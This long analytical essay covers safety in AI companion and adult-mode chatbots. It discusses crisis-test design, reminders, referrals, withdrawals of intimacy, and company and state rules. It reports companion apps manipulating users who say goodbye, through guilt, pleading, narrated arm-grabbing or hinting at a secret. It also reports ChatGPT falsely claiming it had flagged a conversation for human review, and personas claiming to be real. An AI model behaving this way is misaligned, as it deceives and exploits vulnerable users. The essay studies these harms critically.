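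In OpenAI's August scores, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for avoiding disallowed sexual content fell from 97.0% to 91.4% in the same release as its self-harm score fell. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-harm score fell almost as far, but its sexual content score stayed at about 97%. Something other than looser limits on sexual content must explain Luna's fall, and it may explain Sol's too. The sexual content score also doesn't measure what ChatGPT allowed in practice, because OpenAI uses a filter outside the model to stop graphic erotica from reaching users.

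Random variation in training can also distort results. In Fraser's tests, it could make two models trained in the same way on the same material differ by nine percentage points in the share of unsafe requests they fulfilled. A company that compared one model trained for an adult mode with one ordinary model might mistake such variation for an effect of erotica, or miss a real effect, so it should train several versions of each.

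### A test with adult mode on and off

MIRROR-Eval shows that some products are much more dangerous than others, but the products differ in their models, hidden instructions, filters and personas as well as in what they permit. The ranking doesn't simply follow whether a product allows sexual content. Character.AI filters explicit content, yet its three personas did worse than every other product. Banning sexual content is evidently not enough to make a companion app safe in a crisis, but these results don't establish whether lifting such a ban would make a safe assistant less safe.

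To answer it, researchers would have to use one model, with the same simulated users and the same scripts, and change only the adult setting. At least three comparisons would be useful:

- **An ordinary conversation that turns suicidal, with the mode on or off.** The user never mentions romance or sex, so any difference must come from the setting itself, including any extra training behind it.
- **A chaste romance that turns suicidal, with the mode on or off.** This tests whether the setting changes how the chatbot behaves in a role that both versions allow.
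- **An explicit role-play and a chaste one, both with the mode on.** The persona and the crisis message stay the same, so the difference shows what explicit content adds.

A fourth comparison could have the user ask for explicit role-play with the mode on and off, but the results would be easier to misread. With the mode off, the chatbot would refuse, so the user would reach the crisis after a rejection instead of a sex scene. This would compare the two products fairly but would not isolate the effect of sexual content.

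Judges should not know which setting produced a reply. Researchers could show them only the crisis message and what followed, and have clinicians check a sample. Judges should record whether the chatbot stopped the role-play, asked about the user's safety and stayed in the conversation, as well as whether it made a referral, because a referral alone does not show that the user got help.

The necessary size depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose that the chatbot refers the user to help in 90% of conversations with the mode off, which is close to the average for general assistants in MIRROR-Eval, and that researchers want to detect a fall to 80%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second:

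n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196

Each setting therefore needs about 200 conversations. With 120, the number per product in MIRROR-Eval, the chance of detecting the fall would be only about 59%. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would take roughly 700 conversations in each setting.

The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, but ten conversations with the same simulated widow are less informative than one each with ten different people. If results for the same user had a correlation of 0.1, holding ten conversations per user would raise the number of conversations needed by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 380 in each setting. That would require 38 different users rather than six. Using the same scripts in both settings would recover some of the lost precision.

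A company could run this test before every release, because a few hundred simulated conversations cost very little. The test would still miss rare disasters. If the chatbot never encouraged a simulated user to die in 200 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The test would also reveal little about emotional dependence, because a simulated user can say that it misses the chatbot but does not lose sleep or stop seeing friends.

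## What happens when protections are added or intimacy is withdrawn

Tests with simulated users can show what a chatbot writes in a crisis, but not whether a reminder, referral or interruption helps a real person. The most direct experiments with real people examine goodbyes, and they show that a chatbot can delay someone who wants to leave. Much of the other evidence comes from cases where companies removed intimacy from users who already had it. More users wrote about distress after these changes.

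### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues that chatbots should repeat during emotional conversations that they are AI systems with clear limits, because one notice at the start is not enough.

Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who research media and public health, doubt that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot makes them less attached to it (commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, described by Michigan State University, 2026). Reminders would reduce attachment if people became attached because they forgot what they were talking to, but Laestadius says the evidence does not currently support that idea, according to The Independent. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so won't judge or tease them, and a reminder may only confirm their reason for trusting it.

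Reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot may also hurt people who turned to it because they had nobody else. Campos-Castillo worries most that a user who is told the companion can't be reached in this reality may attempt suicide to join it. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

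That message shows that a user can have this wish, but not that a reminder caused it. The commentary makes an argument rather than reporting a trial, and both researchers call for studies of what reminders do and how to word them. Reminders might also help some people by correcting a false belief, such as Thongbue Wongbandue's belief that a Meta persona was a real woman, even if they do nothing to reduce attachment.

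Reminders that the partner is a chatbot need careful wording in an intimate role-play. "I can't be with you in this world" suggests that the couple could meet in another one. "I'm a program, and there is no other place where we could meet" avoids that suggestion. A company could put routine reminders between scenes and hold them back while a user is in despair, but the chatbot should still answer truthfully whenever a user sincerely asks whether the partner is real.

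### Break reminders

Gambling websites have for years shown players pop-ups during long sessions. Most players keep gambling after seeing one, although a few stop. A chatbot user can dismiss a reminder just as easily, so a company shouldn't expect much from reminders alone.

How the company introduces the reminder may matter. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, reviews research on social media and other software in which people experienced imposed changes as a loss of control, but adapted better to changes they could choose and adjust. That research was not about breaks, but it suggests letting users set their own limit, such as midnight on work nights, while they are calm.

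A romantic persona can also undermine a reminder to take a break. If the app suggests a break and the character replies "Just one more dance", the user has to turn down a romantic partner in order to leave. The reminder should therefore come at the end of a scene, as a message from the app, not the character, and the character should then let the user leave.

### When a chatbot won't accept a goodbye

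*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps treat departing users. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, including Replika and Character.AI, 37.4% of the goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never sent one, so a companion app can evidently work without such messages.

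The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Everyone then sent a farewell, and Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time the user stayed | Average number of further messages |
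|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm in a narrated action | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

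Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. The hint made them curious, while the other tactics mostly provoked annoyed or polite replies. None worked by making the conversation more enjoyable. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative message, and in about three-quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave.

Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed, but this is weak evidence about attached users, because these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt did make one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees reconsider deleting her app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that a distressed chatbot's pleas will work better on people who are more attached to it, because they feel responsible for its welfare. De Freitas and colleagues did find that the hint was equally effective after five and 15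 minutes of conversation, but ten extra minutes is too little time to form a relationship.

A rule that banned only guilt would miss the most effective tactic, which is hinting at a secret when the user says goodbye. Companies also have little commercial reason to stop using it. When another 1,137 adults read the replies, those in which the chatbot begged or described grabbing the user's arm made many of them want to quit the app and warn others, but the hint did not. A better rule would require the chatbot to accept a goodbye without adding a plea, a question or a hint of a secret.

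Role-play makes it harder to recognise a goodbye. A user who writes "My ship sails at dawn" is probably continuing the story, but one who writes "I've got work tomorrow" probably wants to leave. When the chatbot can't tell, it should assume that the user wants to leave, because the user can correct that mistake in one line. The rule would also have to cover notifications, since many people leave without saying goodbye. Only 12 to 23% of conversations in the three collections the researchers examined contained a farewell.

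### Referrals and breaks in character

Tests of crisis referral usually measure how often a chatbot recommends help, but a referral protects someone only if they act on it. A person in love with a chatbot's persona may instead take a hotline number as a sign that the relationship is over.

Users can react badly when a familiar chatbot suddenly behaves differently. After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, its companions responded to sexual messages with "let's change the subject". Users described sexual rejection and heartbreak (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Some users complained that the switch interrupted established conversations.

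These complaints cannot show whether the switch protected anyone in danger, because people it helped may never have posted about it. But they suggest that a chatbot should explain why it is breaking character. It could write, "I'm pausing the story to ask you something outside it. Are you thinking of killing yourself?" It could add that the user has done nothing wrong and that the conversation will stay open.

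The chatbot must also be honest about what help it can arrange. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analyses more than a million words of chat logs from Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced that the world's fate depended on him. When Brooks recovered and wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

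Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Better detection would not have helped him unless someone had acted on the flags. It would be an even worse failure if a romantic chatbot promised to get help and none came, because the user might stop looking for help elsewhere.

### The cost of false alarms

A company has to decide how confident it must be before it interrupts, asks a question or involves another person. In the following example, a hypothetical detector monitors one million weekly users. The example uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags either 1% or 3% of everyone else. The 3% rate represents a product where many people write dark fiction.

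| | 1% wrongly flagged | 3% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| True alarms | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 29,955 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 12% | 4% |

The detector misses 150 people in both cases, but dark fiction triples the false alarms. A rule that stopped the scene at every alarm would then interrupt about 22 people without these signs for each person with them.

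A plain question does much less harm when the alarm is false, and the answer helps the chatbot decide what to do next. Suppose 80% of the people flagged correctly and 5% of those flagged wrongly give a worrying answer. Even in the product with dark fiction, that would leave 1,080 true alarms and about 1,500 false ones, raising the share of real alarms from 4% to 42%. But 270 people in trouble would hide it, so the chatbot should show a crisis line to everyone it asks, whatever they answer.

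The question also makes human review more practical. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking all 31,305 alarms would take about 130 full-time staff, while checking only the worrying answers would take about 11. For a product with a billion users, those figures would be about 130,000 and 11,000.

When a user makes the danger explicit, for example by writing that they have the pills in front of them, the chatbot should stop the role-play immediately and try to connect them with a person. The gradual response is for ambiguous messages, which are more common in dark fiction.

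### Who gets to read the conversation

Human review is a serious intrusion when the conversation is sexual. The reviewer may learn about an affair, a fantasy or a sexual orientation that the user has told nobody about. In the example with dark fiction, sending every alarm to a reviewer would expose the private conversations of almost 30,000 people a week who showed no signs of suicidal planning.

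The safeguard could also become less effective once users know that an employee might read their messages. If people confide in chatbots because machines don't judge them, as Campos-Castillo suggests, they may then stop mentioning suicide. Concealing the practice would prevent this only until users found out.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, proposes that companies estimate attachment from voluntary surveys and from usage, such as sustained daily use or repeated returns after a notice of withdrawal. Nobody would then have to read users' conversations to estimate attachment. But long use can be harmless. Companies also cannot detect a suicidal plan from usage logs, so a program has to scan the messages for signs of crisis. The company could still delete the results of false alarms and show reviewers only the messages around an alarm. Showing them less of the conversation would protect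 privacy better, but would also make it harder to recognise fiction.

Alerts to a trusted person raise the same problem more personally, because the recipient knows the user. Even a short message could reveal a relationship that the user has kept secret from a spouse. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that people grieving for an artificial companion may play down their distress because they expect others to judge them. Fear of judgment could also stop users from naming a trusted contact.

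An adult should therefore choose the contact in advance and decide what the alert may contain. "Please check on Sam tonight" is enough, without a transcript or any mention of the persona. The company should send it only after a worrying answer or an explicit statement of danger. If it sent one for every alarm, most contacts would soon ignore them.

### Replika without erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning its users. The company had good reason to act. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes users who complained of uninvited sexual behaviour from Replika, including one who wrote that it continued after they said they were a minor.

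De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Before the removal, positive and negative posts were about equally common. Afterwards there were 141 negative posts a day and 60 positive ones. The researchers found no similar rise in negativity in the same period of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from four (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), a fivefold increase in share from a very low level. Such phrases are an imperfect guide to distress. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental-health problems, only 34 explicitly mentioned a struggle of this kind, and 32 blamed it on changes to Replika. People who were upset also had more reason to post, so the figures don't measure what share of Replika's users became distressed.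 But the forum's moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

It is also unclear how much of the distress was about sex. Only paying subscribers had access to erotic role-play, yet free users also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of such a change by randomly assigning 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either made their companion cold and uninterested in them or changed nothing. People who imagined the cold companion, with no option to return to the old version, rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 among those who imagined no change.

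People may therefore have grieved more for a familiar partner than for a sexual feature. Evidence from an imagined update is weaker than evidence from a real one, but it supports the same conclusion as the free users' complaints. A company that has to withdraw explicit content could do less harm by keeping the companion's personality intact.

### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It replaced the model with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored GPT-4o for paying users within days of protests, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also recounts. According to Wu, OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice.

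Lai studied reactions to the first withdrawal in 1,482 English posts tagged #keep4o, from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wished for a chance to say goodbye. Only 31 posts described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", but these were over three times as likely as most others to demand rights or a say in the decision. Users seem to have objected separately to losing a companion and to having no choice about it.

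Naito examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The difference may reflect how people write on the sites he searched as much as how they felt. Neither study can show how many of ChatGPT's users were attached to GPT-4o, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. Neither measured anyone's mental health.

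*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* compares the August withdrawal with Replika's and reports that the Replika change brought more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more mentions of having lost the companion entirely. This fits the idea that people become more attached in a companion app. But the changes also differed. Replika kept its partners but made them refuse sex, while OpenAI replaced a whole model and soon restored the old one.

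OpenAI also had a safety reason to retire GPT-4o, which endorsed far more delusions than GPT-5.4 in Moore and colleagues' tests. Restoring GPT-4o relieved some users' grief but kept a riskier model available for six more months. Naito warns that attachment shortens the time a company has to change a model without a backlash. This is a reason to test a romantic persona thoroughly before release, when the company can fix it without taking away anyone's partner.

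### Why sudden restrictions hurt

A restriction can cause harm even when it removes something dangerous. It may suddenly take away what a person uses to calm down. If the companion keeps its name and face but refuses affection, the user may take a policy change as a personal rejection. Friends may not see the loss as real, so the user may have to cope alone.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison, lists 30 times a company changed or ended people's relationships with a chatbot, half of them at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old version or a final farewell.

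For 19 of these events, the researchers used software to look for signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They adjusted for trends in three unrelated forums. On average, when a change took effect, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5%, and the odds that it contained anxious language rose by 10.1%.

The details of the change mattered more than these averages suggest:

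- **Loss of something the relationship depended on.** Removing a persona, a model or romantic conversation, for example, had a worse immediate effect on suicidal language than changes that left the relationship intact. The odds were 46% higher by comparison.
- **No practical help.** The immediate effect on lonely language was worse when companies offered none, with odds 49% higher than when they offered some.
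- **No adequate notice.** This made no clear difference at first, but depressive language then grew by about 1.4% a day relative to events with notice.

The estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 19 events, and the researchers mostly chose changes that had already caused visible protest. The software was not designed for people mourning a chatbot, so it may have counted talk of a companion's "death" as talk of suicide. The language of grief also became more positive in tone after changes that broke the relationship, which doesn't fit the general picture. The study is good evidence that such changes upset these communities, but it cannot show how many people came to harm.

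### Notice, continuity and gradual change

Notice gives people time to say goodbye and find other support. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning participants that an immersive AI interaction would end reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among those who were more attached. But notice does not prevent grief. The companion app Soulmate gave about a week's warning before it shut down in 2023, and its users still organised digital funerals (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, *"Death" of a Chatbot*, 2026).

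Continuity means keeping whatever the company has no reason to remove, such as the companion's name, manner and memories. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reports that Replika users grieved in December 2020 when an update wiped their shared history. A company that withdraws erotica should therefore preserve these memories. But if it is acting because the persona makes users dependent, it would also have to change the persona by reducing the companion's claims of feelings and its pleas.

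An option to return to the old version may also help. In the experiment with the imagined cold companion, it reduced expected mourning from 51 to 39. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who believed a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while people who ended the relationship themselves reached more closure. Certainty may explain both findings, since a button that restores the old companion gives users certainty, while a rumour that the right prompt will bring him back leaves them unsure. Companies should state plainly which changes are permanent.

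Gradual change gives people time to build other habits. Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day before ending their access to it in late November 2025. Some users still called the ban "absolute hell". This case doesn't show whether the two-hour limit helped, because no comparable group lost access all at once.

These methods suit changes that affect all users, but a chatbot that is encouraging a particular person to die has to stop at once. Even then, it can explain why it is stopping, stay in the conversation and say whether the romance can resume. A pause of one evening is a much smaller loss than the permanent changes in these studies, provided the user knows it is temporary.

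### Users who go elsewhere

People who lose a companion sometimes try to recreate it. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 Soulmate users, in which participants often tried to do this on another platform. Some Replika users looked for ways around the new filter. But Lai found few stories of users moving to another service after GPT-4o's first withdrawal. Many of these users believed that their companion could exist only in that model, so they campaigned for its return. Posts from a campaign would also not include people who had quietly left.

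Nobody can estimate from these accounts how many users a restriction drives away, but a rough calculation shows that the departure of a minority could cancel its benefit. In the simulated crises described earlier, general assistants averaged 5.0 harmful behaviours per conversation and companion apps 15.1. If a restriction halved the assistants' figure to 2.5 but 20% of their users moved to companion apps, the average across the whole group would return to 5.0.

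Those scores measure harmful replies, not injuries, and the people who leave may be the most attached and so most at risk. If so, fewer than 20% would need to leave to cancel the benefit. Some safeguards are also more likely than others to drive users to other products. Someone who wants erotica may leave a product that bans it, but few people are likely to leave because their chatbot lets them end a conversation. Before introducing a restriction, a company could invite users to join a follow-up study, then ask those who leave what they use instead.

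## Company policies and laws

A company that is alone in restricting its chatbot may lose users to less careful products, whereas a law can bind every company. Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, mostly to protect minors and suicidal users. China has gone further and forbidden companies to design chatbots that make users of any age dependent. None of these laws gives adults stronger relational safeguards when a chatbot is allowed to write erotica for them, and neither do the published rules of OpenAI or xAI.

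### OpenAI's rules for adults

Two weeks after Altman's post about erotica, OpenAI (2025) published a new version of its Model Spec, which labels each rule by who can override it. No user, developer or system message (hidden instructions that OpenAI sends with a conversation) can override a "root" rule. OpenAI can change a "system" rule through a system message, and users can change a "user" rule for themselves.

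The default ban on erotica is a system rule, while the bans on encouraging self-harm, delusions and mania are root rules. Another root rule, "Respect real-world ties", forbids any relationship that weakens the user's ability or desire to be close to other people. OpenAI could therefore allow erotica for verified adults with one hidden instruction, and all the root rules would still apply. On paper, this is the policy of equal protection, because the permission doesn't add or remove any relational safeguards.

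In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write it without explicit detail. In another, a user says they are developing romantic feelings for the chatbot and asks if that is okay. The chatbot may answer that it is, as long as the feelings don't harm the user's relationships or make them withdraw from what matters to them. It must not reply that it feels a special connection too, or that it sees the user as other people never could. It also must not start flirting on its own initiative.

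These limits are harder to apply in role-play, which the rule on real-world ties doesn't mention. If a user asks the chatbot to play Tomas, a ship's carpenter, and declare his love, the chatbot hasn't started the flirtation. But a year of such declarations might still weaken the user's desire for human company. OpenAI would need to decide how the limits apply to role-play before it released an adult mode.

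The rule on supporting users who discuss their mental health is only a user rule, so a user could ask the chatbot to raise concerns in a different style. The root rule would still require the chatbot to urge them to get immediate help if they were in imminent danger. This would allow the kind of safeguard suggested earlier, in which people choose before an intimate scene how the chatbot should interrupt it.

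### Why a ban on claimed feelings stops at 18

OpenAI's rules for teenagers are stricter. In December 2025 it told its models to avoid immersive romantic role-play with under-18s, CDO Magazine reports, a week after 42 state attorneys general asked technology companies for more protections. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version must avoid romantic language and must not encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally or suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that it may not use terms of endearment and that teenagers get more frequent break reminders.

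Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, says in Fortune (2026) that staff chose these limits by listing cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship" with the model. Many of the same cues could presumably affect adults, so OpenAI needs a reason to remove them only for teenagers.

Its main reason is that teenagers are still developing. In OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, says that young people may benefit from AI if they balance it with human contact, which is critical to their social, psychological and even biological development. A 15-year-old whose only experience of romance is with a chatbot may miss experiences that a 40-year-old has already had. Altman would also put safety before privacy and freedom for teenagers but give adults more autonomy, according to Fortune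 (2025). Banning romantic language for everyone would stop disabled or socially anxious adults from having chatbot romances that some therapists think could help them.

Elgan gives a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI chose profit over users' welfare. He calls this the "only conclusion available" and argues that attachment is profitable because someone in love with a chatbot won't switch to a rival. The incentive is real, but the conclusion goes too far. OpenAI's rules already forbid ChatGPT to encourage exclusive bonds with adults, and respect for adults' choices could explain much of the remaining difference.

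The developmental argument justifies stricter rules for teenagers, but it doesn't justify having no rule for adults. Adults also form unhealthy relationships with chatbots (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). In the Kirk trial, adults became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious after a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot. Jonathan Gavalas and Thongbue Wongbandue were also adults, aged 36 and 76.

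The age limit of 18 makes most sense for romantic language that the user has requested. An adult who writes a love story with Tomas knows that he and his declarations of love are fictional. The limit makes much less sense when the chatbot sincerely claims to have feelings, either unprompted or in answer to a serious question, because the evidence for that claim is no stronger when the user is an adult.

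Banning sincere claims for all users would also protect minors whom the age check mistakes for adults. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that some state laws apply restrictions to everyone so that companies don't have to verify ages.

### Grok's rules for its users

xAI now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, allow people to use Grok from the age of 13, with a parent's permission until they are 18. The terms warn that some features, or suggestive language from the user, may lead to "sexual situations". SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users to sexualise children, undress real people in pictures or depict them pornographically, but doesn't forbid erotica about invented adults.

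Both documents mainly regulate the user's behavior, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec regulates the model's. The acceptable use policy doesn't prohibit a Grok companion from begging a lonely man to stay every night. Under the terms, customers also use the service at their own risk, and the company excludes liability for "emotional" harm as far as the law allows.

SpaceXSI's contract with customers contains no rules for its models, but the company may keep them elsewhere. What outsiders have learned about its companions, though, suggests that it doesn't. According to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, xAI's instructions for Ani, the anime girlfriend it launched for paying subscribers in 2025, described her as codependent.

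Common Sense Media (2026), a group that assesses technology for families, tested Grok in January. Users could raise their relationship level with a companion and keep up daily "streaks" to unlock special clothing for it. The group calls the streaks "gambling-like rewards". The app also sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenes. The group's shorter review warns that companions may act jealous and compare themselves with the user's real friends. Grok also rarely directed users to help unless they mentioned self-harm very explicitly.

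The group was mainly concerned with children, and SpaceXSI may have changed the app since. But levels, streaks and notifications work the same way on adults. These features also fit the priorities that former employees describe in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The employees say the company loosened its limits on sexual material while Musk promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which counts how long people spend talking to Grok.

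Grok's companions combine explicit text with a romantic persona and relationship-seeking behavior, and the app rewards people for coming back. Permission for erotica has come with features that encourage attachment rather than added protection against it. By contrast, Anthropic trains Claude to discourage sexual role-play, and Character.AI filters explicit content. But Character.AI's poor results in simulated crises show that a filter does little for relational safety.

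### What American states require for adults

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, September 2026) compares the twelve state laws on companion bots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. MultiState also counted twelve in June but named only eleven, because Hawaii's governor had not yet signed the bill there.

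All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. These duties cover adults. All the laws except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, which generally include blocking explicit content and preventing emotional manipulation and dependence.

According to MultiState, New York requires companion chatbots to remind adults every three hours during a conversation that they are talking to AI, and Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island will require the same. Connecticut and Washington will also require reminders every three hours for adults, and every hour for minors. Accounts of the laws often confuse these repeated reminders with a single disclosure.

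In California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon, only minors are entitled to the three-hour reminder. California's SB 243 requires a company to tell an adult that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person could be misled, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. A woman who knows that her boyfriend is software might never see a notice, but this may make little difference, since it is doubtful that reminders reduce attachment.

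California Assembly's *AB 2023* (2026), a committee's analysis of a later bill, also describes SB 243's break reminders and limits on explicit material as protections for minors. The crisis protocol is the law's main protection for adults. To comply with the law, Inflection AI publicly committed in its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) to have its chatbot, Pi, acknowledge a suicidal user's distress, encourage them to seek support and direct them to local services.

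Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to go beyond a hotline referral and escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires them to use clinical best practice in deciding what to do if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. These requirements are closer to what Gavalas needed, if Google is right that Gemini referred him to a hotline many times.

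Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will prohibit chatbots from explicitly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Several other states apply this rule only to minors. The Washington law would cover a persona like the one that told Wongbandue it was a real woman. But its ban on manipulative tactics, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, protects only minors, according to Just Security.

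The evidence gives legislators little reason to limit the rule on goodbyes to minors. The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested worked on adults, and the woman whose AI companion threatened to kill itself if she left was also an adult. A state could extend the rule to everyone without restricting romantic or explicit scenes, because it would apply only once the user wanted to leave.

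### Which chatbots the state laws cover

Most of the state laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are worded more broadly and cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All the state laws except Hawaii's exempt business tools and other products with a narrow purpose.

The narrower definitions fit a companion app better than a general assistant that some users treat as a lover. MultiState says that laws typically cover chatbots that remember the user and keep up a conversation about their personal life, and that some cover only those that also ask unprompted personal questions. Most laws exempt products whose primary purpose is not companionship. Writing a sex scene meets none of these conditions, so producing erotica would probably not be enough to bring ChatGPT under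 such a law. A persona that asked every evening about the user's day might be covered.

### China's rule against emotional dependence

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services have been in force since 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality and sustain an emotional interaction, and exempt ordinary work assistants and customer service. Just Security describes duties that protect every user:

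- **Design.** A company may not cater to users so excessively that it makes them dependent or damages their real relationships. It may not use emotional manipulation to push them into decisions against their own interests.
- **Warnings.** The service must tell users that they are talking to AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and display a prominent warning if it detects overdependence.
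- **Crisis.** If the company detects a real crisis, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

China bars minors from having virtual partners and requires a parent's consent for children under 14 to use other humanlike AI services. Adults may have romantic chatbots, but not sexually explicit ones, because Chinese law bans pornography for everyone. China's rules therefore can't show whether chatbots that allow erotica should have added safeguards, but they do regulate non-explicit romance as a possible source of dependence.

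The measures also require companies to assess safety when they launch a service, add features or pass one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Companies file the result with provincial regulators, and app stores must confirm the filing before they list the app. Yet emotional dependence is not one of the eight areas in the assessment. Regulators may see it only indirectly, for instance through figures on how long people use the service.

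The measures forbid companies to induce dependence, and the quickest way to comply was to remove companions that people already depended on. Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users in March, and Qwen, with about 166 million, closed their custom personas around the deadline, after ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so in June. On the social platform Rednote, users mourned companions they had talked to every day for two years, and some had lost chatbots modelled on dead relatives.

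ByteDance, which runs Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Smaller apps also kept their personas running. If many people moved to these apps, the rule may have concentrated attached users in products that emphasize attachment more, some of which are less supervised. Nobody has yet published figures on where the users went or how they fared, so the rollout is better evidence of how companies react to a vague deadline than of whether a rule on dependence protects people.

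The European Union's AI Act takes a narrower approach that also covers adults. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a companion chatbot that talked a user out of taking antipsychotic medication, if the company's techniques were manipulative, but probably not one that kept people chatting for an extra minute after they said goodbye.

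### Who each protection covers

In the table, "all adults" means every adult who uses a product that the rule covers. The state entries cover the twelve states with companion chatbot laws, and nine of those laws are not yet in force. OpenAI's entries describe its own policies, not legal duties.

| Protection | Minors | All adults | Only users of explicit or romantic services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | 12 states, China | 12 states (in California, only if a reasonable person could be misled), China | None |
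| Repeated AI or break reminders | 11 states, China, OpenAI | 7 states, China, OpenAI | None |
| Help in a suicidal crisis | 12 states, China, OpenAI | 12 states, China, OpenAI | None |
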